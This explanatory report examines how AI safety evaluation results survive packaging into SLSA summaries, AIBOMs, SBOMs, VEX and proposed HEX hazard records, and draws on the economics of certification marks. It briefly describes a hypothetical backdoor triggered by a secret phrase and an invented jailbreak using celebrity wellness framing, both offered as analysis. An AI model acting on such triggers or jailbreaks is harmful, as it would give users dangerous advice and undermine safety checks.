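None of these steps uses a rate. A company that instead received the CycloneDX model card could set a stricter rule, such as requiring the upper bound of every interval to be below 5%. The fictional model would pass on the overall rate, at 3.6%, but fail on the weakest category, at 15.0%. If the rule applied only to the first metric in the file, the model would be released.

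SLSA (2025) published a worked example that shows how details disappear during a software release. It follows a real release of Fritoto, a joke program that certifies whether software was built on a Friday. The developers generate a bill of materials, then scan for known vulnerabilities and find two, which they had planted for the demonstration. They sign two VEX statements (declarations of whether a known vulnerability affects a product) saying that neither affects Fritoto. They then run the program's tests and attest to the results.

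A policy engine called AMPEL then checks that the bill of materials exists, that every test passed and that no exploitable vulnerabilities remain. It ignores the two flaws because of the signed statements, and the build goes ahead. Afterwards AMPEL applies another policy on the security of the build and the source code, and issues a summary with the result `PASSED` for each version of the program.

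A user who downloads Fritoto runs a final check that confirms the security level of the build, the security level of the components, the identity of the verifier and the address of the file. All four lines show `PASS`, but none of them covers the tests, the two flaws or the developers' judgement that the flaws were harmless. The user can still find these records in a bundle of 17 attestations that the project publishes with the program. An AI developer could publish a similar bundle containing its category rates and its results from tests without safeguards. A small buyer could then rely on the short check, while a careful one could open the bundle.

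The example also shows how missing information can weaken a check. The developers wanted to confirm which source code went into the tool that builds Fritoto, but the tool's attestation didn't include this, so they kept the rule in the policy and switched off its enforcement. That may be fine in a demonstration, but a safety policy could also contain an unenforced rule, such as "the rate with safeguards off must be below 5%", and the summary would still be `PASSED`.

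### Why an added caveat may have no effect

An evaluator who finds a format too narrow can add fields to it. Suppose the fictional evaluator adds `"safeguardsOffResult": "FAILED"` to the SLSA summary. A person reading the file would see the warning, but most deployment checks would ignore the new field and release the model anyway. The in-toto parsing rules, which SLSA's summary follows, require a program to ignore fields it doesn't recognise unless the specification for that type of claim makes an exception.

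Without the rule, every new field would break older software, and the format could hardly develop. in-toto makes the rule safe with its monotonic principle, which requires that ignoring a field never turns a refusal into an approval. Extension fields must follow this principle and must not change the meaning of any other field.

The evaluator's warning breaks the principle, because a check that processes `safeguardsOffResult` would block the model, while one that ignores it would release the model. A caveat meant to stop a deployment therefore can't properly be an extension, even though an extension is the obvious thing to add.

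The way round this is to turn the warning into evidence that the recipient has to ask for. The specification's own example is to replace "deny if a 'has vulnerabilities' attestation exists" with a rule that denies approval unless there is an attestation of no vulnerabilities. For the fictional model, the evaluator could add the figure itself, `"safeguardsOffRate": 0.30`. A company that plans to remove the safeguards would then use this rule:

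> Deny unless `safeguardsOffRate` is present and below 0.05.

If the field is missing or the program can't read it, the answer is no. The same approach works for category rates and a minimum number of requests.

This relies on the recipient to ask for the rate without safeguards, though. The company sorting invoices has no reason to ask, and its check would rightly ignore the field. The company that plans to switch the safeguards off has to know to ask, and a buyer who knew that would probably have found the 30% anyway. For a caveat that every recipient should consider, the evaluator would do better to define a new type of claim. Older checks wouldn't recognise the type, so they wouldn't find the summary they expect and would block the model until somebody looked at it.

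### How much people fill in

Official guidance covers much less than an unusually diligent evaluator would record. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). The seven countries' cybersecurity agencies had agreed on the list in collaboration with the European Commission. The elements are voluntary and include a model's known limitations, links to its model card or system card, security controls such as input and output filters, and security metrics such as resistance to manipulation.

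None of the elements records the results of a safety evaluation. An AIBOM for the fictional model could include every element and record that filters exist without recording that they cut the unsafe-answer rate from 30% to 2%. The omission is understandable because the group's purpose was cybersecurity. The group also considered an element for how autonomously a system acts but left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through safety requirements.

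In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) measured what AIBOMs contain when software produces them from public documentation. From 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, they kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each one, they ran an OWASP tool that reads the model's page and writes a CycloneDX file, then checked which fields had content.

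| Field | AIBOMs with content | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four required fields | 97,940 | 100% |
| Licence | 71,640 | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 38,542 | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16,393 | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9,555 | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 211 | 0.22% |
| Metric | 0 | 0% |
| Intended use | 0 | 0% |
| Compliance with a standard | 0 | 0% |

The perfect score for required fields is easy to achieve. The four fields are the format's name and version, a serial number and the file's version. They describe the AIBOM rather than the model, and the tool can fill them in without reading anything. The fields in the model-card category were 19.51% complete on average.

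A field can be filled in without being informative. Nearly every AIBOM had a description, but all except 211 were placeholders. Erfan and colleagues checked only the descriptions for this, so some of the 9,555 safety-risk assessments may be placeholders too. The 9,555 figure also can't show how many of those developers ran a test.

The tool gives each AIBOM an overall score out of 100, and the average was 54.31. Model-card information is worth only 30 points. Before penalties for missing fields, an AIBOM with no model-card information could score 70, which is higher than the best score in the study, 68.7. In practice, AIBOMs with higher scores usually had more model-card information (the correlation was 0.888). But a buyer who set a minimum score of 50 would still accept many AIBOMs with less than a fifth of the model-card information.

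### Whether the format, the developer or the tool is at fault

CycloneDX has fields for metrics, including their slices and confidence intervals, but none of the 97,940 files had a metric. The fields were empty because either the developers hadn't published the information or the tool didn't pick it up, not because the format is too narrow.

The zeros suggest that the tool missed a lot. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% covered evaluation metrics. Their sample was small and may have favoured better-documented models. But even if only one model in a thousand had published a metric, a tool that could extract metrics would have found about 98. The same argument applies to intended use, which has been a standard section of model cards since 2018.

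Mismatched field names may be part of the explanation. The files are in CycloneDX format, but several fields in the study, including the safety-risk assessment and compliance with a standard, have the same names as SPDX fields. CycloneDX stores results under `performanceMetrics`, so a script that looked for `metric` could have missed them.

Developers' habits also matter. The same tool recorded technical limitations in the AIBOMs of 49.04% of models whose pages cited a paper and declared a dataset, but only 7.16% of models whose pages did neither. The tool's faults can't easily explain this sevenfold difference, unless the better-documented pages also happened to use headings that the tool recognised.

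Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may have affected which fields appear. They inspected 100 AIBOMs by hand, but compared them only with the tool's own score reports. This confirmed that they had copied the scores correctly, but not that the tool had read the model pages correctly. Comparing the same 100 files with the original pages could show roughly how much the tool affected the 9.76% figure for safety-risk assessments. Until then, it is better to read that figure as the share of models whose safety information reached a machine-readable file than as the share that have safety information at all.

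An empty field doesn't show whether the developer never published a limitation or the tool missed it. The difference matters to recipients because a regulator can ask the developer for an unpublished limitation, while a buyer can read a published one on the model's page. In its guidelines, the G7 group already asks authors to state when they don't know a version number or digest. AIBOM tools could extend this practice to test results by recording "no result published" separately from "no result found".

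## What software bills of materials show

The AI bill of materials is adapted from the software bill of materials (SBOM), which has a simpler purpose. An SBOM lists a program's components, many of which come from other developers, but contains no verdict on the program. The recipient compares the list with public records of known flaws and can repeat the comparison whenever somebody discovers a new one.

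In 2021 the NTIA, a US government agency, set seven minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM). *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) explains that five of them describe each component: its supplier, name, version, another unique identifier, and its relationship to the other components. The remaining two record who authored the SBOM and when it was created.

### How a list answers a new question

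In December 2021, security researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a Java library that programs use to record events. An attacker could run code on a server by getting a program to log specially written text, such as a username. Log4j was in a huge number of products, often because another component used it, so many companies didn't know which of their systems contained it.

Suppose a company had bought 200 programs, each with a security scan from November 2021 marked `PASSED`. All 200 results could have been correct, because no database listed the Log4j flaw yet. When the flaw became public in December, the company couldn't have used those results to find the programs at risk. With an SBOM for each program, it could have searched for Log4j versions 2.0 through 2.14.1. When researchers found a few days later that the first fix, version 2.15.0, was incomplete, the company could have searched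 for that version too.

As with a rate and a flag, a recipient can work out the answer from the list, but not the reverse. The recipient can also use the list to answer other questions later. However, the search works only if the SBOM includes the component and its version. Without the version, the company knows only that the program might be at risk, and if Log4j itself is missing from the list, the program looks safe.

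### What VEX adds

A search for Log4j would also produce false alarms, because a program can contain the library without an attacker being able to exploit it. VEX statements, which Fritoto's developers used to dismiss two planted flaws, deal with this problem. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, allows four statuses:

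- **Not affected:** the user doesn't need to do anything about the flaw.
- **Affected:** the author recommends action, and has to include a statement describing it.
- **Fixed:** the product contains a fix.
- **Under investigation:** the author doesn't know yet.

VEX has no default status, so a recipient can't treat a missing statement as "not affected". An author who chooses "not affected" has to give one of five reason codes or a written explanation. CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022) required a written explanation every time, but the later rule lets an author give a code instead.

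CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) gives examples for each code. Only the first example in this table is about Log4j, and the others adapt CISA's more general ones.

| Reason code | How it could apply to Log4j | What could make it untrue later |
|---|---|---|
| `component_not_present` | The product contains no Java code | The customer installs an add-on that includes Log4j |
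| `vulnerable_code_not_present` | The product uses an old version of Log4j, from before the flawed feature existed | An update brings in a newer version |
| `vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` | Log4j comes with the product, but the product never runs it | A new feature starts to use it |
| `vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary` | The product logs only hardware faults | An update also logs text from users |
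| `inline_mitigations_already_exist` | The product removes dangerous text before logging it | An attacker finds wording that the product doesn't remove |

A customer needs the reason behind a "not affected" statement to tell which changes would make it wrong. Given the reason, a customer who is about to install a Java add-on knows to check again. A company could also program its deployment check to accept `component_not_present` automatically and send the other four codes to a person.

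The last code applies only if the protection is part of the product, the user cannot turn it off, and it completely prevents every known way of exploiting the flaw. A firewall inside a device would qualify unless the customer could change its settings.

A reason code is still only its author's claim, and CISA describes it that way. The agency doesn't want the statuses to be "a discussion-ending declaration", and leaves recipients free to reject them.

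Developers also have to be willing to write the statements. In *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025), researchers offered ready-made VEX files to 40 projects on GitHub. Two accepted the file, ten rejected it and 28 never reviewed it. Some maintainers worried that the file would go out of date and misrepresent their project's security, but they were willing to adopt VEX if software could update the statements automatically.

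### How complete SBOMs are

Bhuiyan and colleagues examined SBOMs that GitHub had generated for 10,000 popular projects, 1,000 in each of ten programming languages. None met the NTIA minimum, because every one lacked the suppliers' names. An SBOM without those names can still be useful, since a company doesn't need to know who supplied Log4j to search for it.

Missing versions are a more serious problem. Only 41.4% of the SBOMs for Java projects listed a version for every component that the project used directly, compared with 98.8% for Swift. When a direct component has no version, GitHub's tool also leaves out everything that component depends on. Log4j is a Java library that projects often include through another component, so a search of the SBOMs could easily miss it. The omissions also make the statistics look better than they should. Every indirect component on the lists had a version,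 but only because the tool had left out the ones it couldn't trace.

The choice of tool also makes a large difference. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran three SBOM tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects and compared the results with lockfiles, which record the exact version of every installed component.

| Tool | Share of JavaScript components found | Share of Rust components found |
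|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

The JavaScript figures are low mostly because Syft and Trivy often exclude, by design, components that developers use only to build or test a program. This is reasonable for a customer who wants to know what is running on its servers, but less so for one worried about an attack on the developer's build system. The SBOM standards don't specify which of these components to include, so a list can comply with or without them.

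Prado and colleagues also ran the tools without the lockfiles, and Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. A recipient who didn't know why could conclude that the program had no outside components.

Treating a gap in an SBOM as evidence of safety can be dangerous. *No Edges, No Verdict* (2026), a study of 78,000 published SBOMs, considers a rule that dismisses a flaw if the SBOM shows no chain of dependencies leading to the flawed component. Where the tool that generated the SBOM had apparently failed to record the dependencies, the rule would have dismissed 29 different flaws from a list of those that attackers have exploited. The paper argues that recipients should treat such gaps as "unknown". Where the dependency information looked usable, the rule still dismissed 14 exploited flaws, in 0.9% of the SBOMs. Some of those dismissals may have been correct, because a program might never load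 the component.

Newer tools haven't solved these problems. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated 55,444 SBOMs from 3,287 projects, using the October 2024 and October 2025 versions of six tools. The 2024 versions' average agreement on which packages a project contained was between 7.84% and 12.77%, depending on the programming language. They identified licences correctly less than 20% of the time. The main gaps remained in the 2025 versions.

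### How much vulnerability tools agree

If tools list different components, they are likely to report different flaws. In *Vexed by VEX Tools*, Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025) ran seven tools on 48 container images, which are packages containing software and everything needed to run it. One tool reported 191 flaws and another 18,680. Two of the seven had no field for a VEX status.

The researchers measured agreement between two tools as the number of flaws that both reported, divided by the number that at least one reported. The pair that agreed most scored 69.4%. No flaw appeared in all seven reports, so the joint score was 0%. But even if every tool had found all 191 flaws in the shortest report, the joint score would have been at most 191/18,680, or about 1%.

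Tools appear to disagree partly because databases give the same flaw different identifiers. One flaw in Jinja, a tool for producing web pages, has three identifiers in three databases. But counting only flaws with the most common type of identifier raised the best score to just 76%. Giving several tools the same SBOM didn't make them agree either. The tools that used similar databases gave the most similar results. The study compared lists of flaws. It didn't compare suppliers' written reasons for "not affected", which may be more reliable because a supplier knows how its own product works.

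AI agents can now write the verdicts too, but they may be too quick to dismiss a flaw. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can judge if a flaw affects a project and, if it doesn't, explain why. *SCARVA* (2026) applied that approach to its own set of cases with two open-weight models. The agents recognised nearly all the harmless cases, but only 31.5% of the exploitable ones with one model and 40.7% with the other. If one flaw in ten were exploitable, a "not affected" verdict from these agents would lower the chance that a flaw is exploitable only from 10% to 6% or 7%. Adding a second agent to check the first one's work improved the results and produced a log, which gives a human reviewer something to check that a bare status does not.

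### The US government's attestation form

The US government also tried a much simpler approach than SBOMs. From 2024, federal agencies had to collect a standard form from the producers of certain software before using that software. On the form, the producer affirmed that it built its software in secure environments, made a good-faith effort to keep its source code trustworthy, tracked where its components came from, and checked for vulnerabilities.

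The form was a declaration in the ISO sense because the supplier made it about itself. It described how the company worked but not what was in the product, so an agency with a signed form still wouldn't have known whether the product contained Log4j. A supplier that tracked its components could have answered quickly if asked.

The White House budget office (OMB) ended the requirement on January 23, 2026, when *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) rescinded the two memoranda behind it, M-22-18 and M-23-16. The new memorandum criticises them for imposing "unproven and burdensome" processes that "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", diverting agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs, and neglecting insecure hardware. It gives no figures for the form's cost or its effect on security.

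Industry opinion was mixed. Lipner, writing for the software industry group SAFECode in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, says the form wasn't especially burdensome. SAFECode objected mainly that it covered only some of the practices in the government's own secure development framework. A company with a mature security programme would almost certainly have met the requirements anyway. If so, the form may have done little to help agencies choose among the stronger suppliers, though it could still have exposed weak ones that couldn't sign.

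Agencies may still use the form, and may write contracts that require an SBOM on request. For cloud services, OMB advises them to ask for an SBOM of the running system. An agency could therefore ask for a list of components instead of a signed declaration, or ask for neither. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts that this case-by-case approach will create more uncertainty for sellers. The European Union, by contrast, will make SBOMs mandatory from December 2027.

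### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Some facts about an AI system are as easy to check as the version of Log4j. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) present an AIBOM that contains digests of the model file, the software around it and the results it produced. If somebody changes one byte of the model, its digest no longer matches the one in the AIBOM. They tested the system on a model that predicts cancer outcomes, which is much simpler than a chatbot, but digests work the same way for any file.

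An AIBOM could be very useful if someone discovered a problem with one of a model's components. If researchers found that training on a public dataset made models misbehave whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase, a company with complete AIBOMs could immediately search for every model trained on that dataset. A search using AIBOMs like those Erfan and colleagues generated would miss many of these models, because most of those AIBOMs named no datasets.

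But most unsafe behaviour doesn't come from one ingredient. If someone discovers a new way to get round a model's refusals, the recipient can't look up whether its own model is vulnerable. Somebody has to test the model, and the result will be a rate that depends on the prompts and safeguards. You can't work out any of the fictional model's unsafe-answer rates from its ingredients.

For safety evaluations, the closest equivalent of an SBOM is probably the set of transcripts. If a regulator became worried about a kind of advice that the evaluator hadn't graded, someone could search the 500 saved answers for it. This would work only if the original prompts had given the model a reason to offer such advice.

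Government work on AI bills of materials has mostly followed the software model. Radanliev and colleagues cite official guidance that recommends building on existing SBOM formats and adding details such as model digests and training dates. The G7's minimum elements, which leave out safety results, take the same approach.

### A pilot that found a list was not enough

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three pilot studies by a team at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. The first showed the practical limits of this approach. The team designed a detailed AIBOM with ten categories, from training data to ethics. They found that a complete document didn't necessarily help anyone understand a system's security, that many entries relied on publishers' statements nobody could verify, and that filling in the fields by hand would take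 too much work.

The second pilot applied the AIBOM to the laboratory's internal AI platform and to Meta's Llama 3.3 models. The team concluded that a bill of materials can list what an AI system contains but can't show how the components interact to create vulnerabilities. They recommended linking each question to a specific threat, separating questions for developers from questions for the companies that deploy the models, and adding the answer "Undisclosed by publisher" for missing information.

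For the third pilot, they built AI Risk Scanning, a system that tests a model and records the evidence. It has 41 fields in five categories. In a demonstration on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it blocked a file in an unsafe format and another in which the team had altered a single byte. It also ran the model to look for signs that test data had leaked into its training. The team treats these behavioural results as reasons to investigate further, not as certification. It considers single risk scores "often too coarse" and suggests weighting the categories differently for different users.

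The team based its conclusion about bills of materials on experience with one platform, not a controlled comparison, and went on to propose its own alternative. Still, the conclusion is plausible, because even a perfect bill of materials wouldn't include the result of running the model. In the demonstration, the altered byte produced a definite mismatch, while the tests of behaviour gave error rates that somebody had to interpret.

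### A hazard record modelled on VEX

Even if a list of components can't reveal unsafe behaviour, developers could publish a status for each known hazard. Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust*, propose adapting VEX to do this. Developers would use the resulting Hazards Exposure eXchange (HEX) to state whether a hazard affects a model and give a reason, such as `model_use_not_approved`, `guardrails_in_place` or `tuned_out`. A neutral body would number the hazards, and a panel would settle disputes between developers and the people who report problems.

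A record for the fictional model might include these fields:

```json
{
  "hazard": "ASH-2026-0001",
  "status": "unaffected",
  "justification": "guardrails_in_place"
}
```

The company that plans to remove the safeguards would learn from the third line that the verdict depended on them, which it couldn't learn from `PASSED` alone. It still wouldn't see the 30% rate.

The same record would mislead the company building a public service in the weakest category, where the guardrails let through 8% of requests. Under CISA's strict definition of a built-in protection, the developer couldn't claim "not affected", because the safeguards don't prevent the harm completely and some customers can remove them. "Affected" would be more accurate, with a recommended action such as adding a filter for that category. Nearly every general-purpose model would then be "affected" by nearly every hazard, so the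 rate and the recommended action would matter more than the status.

A developer could also misuse `model_use_not_approved` by defining the intended use narrowly. Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect developers to close a report as invalid if it concerns a use outside the stated scope. That is fair if customers avoid those uses, but people ask general chatbots about almost anything.

*Blueprints of Trust*, a follow-up paper by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), proposes a "hazard-aware" system card that links to these records and changes as developers find and fix problems. A company's release software could block any system with a hazard that had no mitigation status. No central body existed to number the hazards, so the paper suggests that developers assign their own numbers for now. The researchers acknowledge that this could cause confusion and overlapping numbers. Vulnerability tools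 already have difficulty matching different names for the same software flaw, and hazards would be harder to match because two developers may describe the same behaviour differently.

The paper illustrates the card with an invented health chatbot. Users discover they can get dangerous medical advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer assigns the hazard a number, makes a safety filter more sensitive and adds an instruction to the system prompt. The new version of the card records the hazard, the date and the changes.

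The sample entry is much more informative than a new `PASSED`, but it doesn't include how often the trick worked before and after the fix. Those rates matter because a stronger filter usually makes the bad answer rarer, whereas a software patch can remove the flawed code entirely. If the trick worked in 40 of 100 attempts before the change and in three of 100 afterwards, the developer might reasonably call it fixed, but a hospital might not.

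## How certification marks and grades affect behaviour

In Blackwell's comparison of a rate with a flag, the model and the test are fixed. In practice, a developer can decline the test, change the model until it passes, or choose an evaluator who is likely to pass it. Economists have studied all of these responses in other markets, where websites, restaurants and companies that sell bonds want a good mark. Not all of their results count against coarse marks.

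### Who asks to be tested

Energy Star, a voluntary US label for home products, shows only that a product's energy use is below a threshold, even though an outside party has to measure the actual figure. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) argue in *Coarse Grades* that withholding the figure can leave the public better informed. A firm that expects a mediocre score may refuse to be graded, but it may accept a "pass" that it shares with better firms. Buyers then have information about more firms, though less about each certified one.

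Suppose products range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and buyers pay $1 for each point of quality they expect. Each seller knows the quality of its product, and applying for a certificate costs it $40 in time and trouble. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only sellers whose products score above 80 apply. The other products have an average quality of 40, so buyers pay $40 for an uncertified product. A seller whose product has a quality of 60 would make $60 − $40 = $20 by applying and $40 by not applying, so it doesn't apply.

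Now suppose the certifier announces only which products score above 50. Certified products average 75 in quality and the rest average 25. The same seller would make $75 − $40 = $35 by applying and $25 by staying out, so it applies.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen judge each scheme by the mean squared error of buyers' estimates. The table gives the square root of that error, in points of quality.

| What the certifier publishes | Error if applying costs $40 | Error if applying costs $10 |
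|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| Exact scores | 20.7 | 2.6 |
| Pass or fail, with a pass mark of 50 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| A plain pass for middling products and exact scores for the best | 10.3 | 1.3 |

In this example, pass-fail grading informs buyers better than exact scores only if applying costs more than about $31. The mixed scheme in the last row, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen call "honors" grading, informs buyers better than both at either cost. They prove that whenever applying costs something, the most informative scheme is always pass-fail or honors grading, rather than publishing exact scores for everyone who applies.

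The proof depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the certifier measures quality perfectly and wants only to inform buyers. It also assumes that every seller faces the same cost, knows its own quality and can't improve it, and that buyers draw the right conclusion when a product has no certificate. If buyers already expect more from some sellers than from others, several letter grades may work better than either scheme.

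The argument applies only when sellers can refuse a label, so we would expect compulsory labels to be more detailed than voluntary ones. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels in developed countries, and only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels. All five compulsory labels gave fine or exact grades. One of them, EnergyGuide, shows how much energy a large appliance uses and what that will cost. The difference fits that expectation, but five compulsory labels are too few to prove much, and governments may have other reasons to publish figures.

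In this model, the sellers who apply are better than those who stay out, but that can be badly wrong if the certifier doesn't check much. TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites displayed on their registration and checkout pages, and it relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal among roughly half a million popular websites, using safety ratings from a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs each site offered and scanned for spyware.

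| Sites | Number | Rated untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With the privacy seal of BBBOnLine, a competitor | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman found that 0.17% of the trustworthy sites in his study had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who saw it had reason to be more careful. The result held when he controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to be judged untrustworthy.

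Some caution is warranted because Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and because SiteAdvisor's tests differed from TRUSTe's rules, which let a site send hundreds of emails a week. The 5.4% also covers only the members among the popular sites. Of all 1,554 members in January 2006, 3.4% were untrustworthy.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before it received the seal. Both sides could be right. A certifier may improve each site a little and still certify a group that is worse than average, because the sites that most need to look trustworthy are the most eager to apply.

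BBBOnLine examined its applicants more closely. Its members look safer than average, but with only three failures among 287 sites, the difference could be due to chance. The scheme also stayed small: it had issued 631 certificates when Edelman checked, and it later closed to new applicants. A demanding certifier may have the participation problem that Harbaugh and Rasmusen describe, even if it publishes only a pass.

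The best sellers also sometimes choose not to display a mark. Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to have a hygiene grade. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues found that restaurants had a grade posted online for only 58% of later inspections. Among restaurants that earned an A, the cleaner ones were less likely to disclose it. The researchers think the cleanest restaurants were showing that they didn't need the grade. If so, a seller without a mark could be very good or bad, and buyers can't safely treat a missing mark as a fail.

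### Effort close to the threshold

A threshold affects where sellers put their effort once they have applied. The best-known evidence comes from Los Angeles County, which began issuing hygiene grade cards to restaurants in January 1998. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing their numerical score instead of a letter. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers hadn't seen the results. By the end of the year, most cities in the county required restaurants to display the card.

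Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* used data from every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 and restaurants' revenue from tax records. Compulsory cards raised the average score by 4.4 points. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change with its score. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and about 0.7% for those with a B, but fell by about 1% for those with a C. A restaurant therefore had a strong reason to raise its score from 89 to 90, which earned an A, but gained nothing by going on to 95.

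Before the cards, the distribution of restaurants' scores was smooth. Afterwards it had a large spike at exactly 90 and a smaller one at 80. Restaurants might have produced the spike at 90 by improving until they reached an A and then stopping, but they would have needed to predict their scores quite precisely. Jin and Leslie think it more likely that inspectors ignored small violations to help restaurants a point or two short. Inspectors deducted two points for an unclean toilet, so overlooking one could turn an 88 into a 90.

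Customers care which explanation is right because only one involves a cleaner kitchen. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions, and estimated that compulsory cards had reduced admissions for food-related illness by 20%. The estimate became very influential. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators had cited it in 61% of the identified debates about introducing restaurant grades.

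Ho and colleagues showed that the result was probably an accident of timing. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that southern California had suffered a very large salmonella outbreak before Los Angeles introduced the cards. Admissions then fell across the region, including in counties that hadn't changed their grading. Jin and Leslie's method produced the same apparent effect in those counties. When Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with the rest of southern California and corrected a fault in the statistical model, they no longer found an effect.

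In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen relative to the rest of California, but agreed that the fall was clear only when compared with the centre and north of the state, and insignificant when compared with the rest of the south. The cards could also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties, which would make an effect harder to see, but Ho and colleagues tested for this and found nothing significant.

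Los Angeles restaurants got higher marks, and customers' response to those marks affected revenue. Nobody in this exchange disputed those findings, but it is doubtful that fewer people fell ill as a result. Ho's earlier study, *Fudging the nudge*, found inflated grades in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

A developer facing the fictional 5% rule would have a similar incentive. Suppose its model gives unsafe answers to 30 of the 500 requests, so it has to eliminate six to pass. Twenty of the 30 are in one difficult category of 100 requests, and the other ten are simple mistakes that a filter could catch. The easiest way to pass is to filter out six of the simple mistakes. The model then passes with 24 unsafe answers, but it still answers 20% of the requests in the difficult category unsafely. If the developer has seen the requests, it could instead train the model on them, but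 the model might still give unsafe answers when users word those requests differently.

Publishing the rate would reward every improvement, not just the one that turns a fail into a pass. But it wouldn't stop a developer from training on the test, and might even encourage it. A mark can still be better than no certification. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) models sellers who can choose how good their products are. A certifier leads them to raise quality, but not as far as they would if buyers could observe quality directly.

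### Certifiers paid by those they certify

Harbaugh and Rasmusen's certifier wants to inform the public. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, considers one that wants to make money, and finds that a monopoly may do best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard. The model works like this:

1. The certifier announces a fee and what it will publish.
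2. Each seller, knowing its own quality, decides whether to pay.
3. Buyers see the certificate, or see that there isn't one, and pay the average quality of the products in that position.

Suppose the products are again spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the fee is the seller's only cost. If the certifier passes everything above 50, certified products sell for $75 and the rest for $25, so a seller will pay up to $50 for the certificate. If the certifier passes everything above 1, the prices are $50.50 and $0.50. The difference is still $50, but nearly every seller now pays for a certificate.

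| What the certifier publishes | Most profitable fee | Sellers who pay | Income per seller in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | $25 | 50% | $12.50 |
| Pass above 50 | $50 | 50% | $25.00 |
| Pass above 1 | $50 | 99% | $49.50 |

Buyers would expect a quality of 50 if there were no certifier, and they expect 50.5 when they see a certificate from the most profitable one. They learn almost nothing, yet sellers pay almost the entire value of their products to avoid being grouped with the worst 1%. The certifier in this model applies its published standard correctly to every product, so an audit of its work would find no errors.

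The way a certifier charges also affects how much it reveals. Credit rating agencies gave inflated grades before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and reformers proposed that they charge a flat fee in advance so that they wouldn't earn more by giving a better rating. Pollrich and Strausz (2023) show in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* that a flat fee can make certificates less informative. A certifier that can charge more for a better certificate can publish every seller's exact quality and still make the largest possible profit. With a flat fee, it can make the same profit only by grouping low-quality sellers with high-quality ones. Their model assumes an honest certifier, so it leaves out the inflation that the reformers wanted to prevent. A regulator may have to choose between the risk of inflated grades and the risk of less informative ones.

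A certifier can sometimes earn more by selling several reports than by selling a single vague verdict. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) describes a landowner who wants to sell a plot that has a 75% chance of being stable enough for a house. An engineer who offers one report on its stability can be sure of earning just under 3/16 of the value of stable land. If the plot is stable when it has either no sinkholes or compact soil, the engineer can be sure of nearly 1/4 by selling a separate report on each. Buyers can't see which reports the owner has bought, so the owner is always tempted to get one more. As the number of reports grows, the most profitable set reveals the land's true value.

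The example works because one good report is enough. Haghpanah and colleagues also consider a taller building, which needs both compact soil and no sinkholes, and in that case two separate reports earn the engineer no more than one. An AI evaluator could sell separate reports on cybersecurity, biology and so on, but safety is closer to the taller building, because a model that is safe in biology can still be dangerous in cybersecurity.

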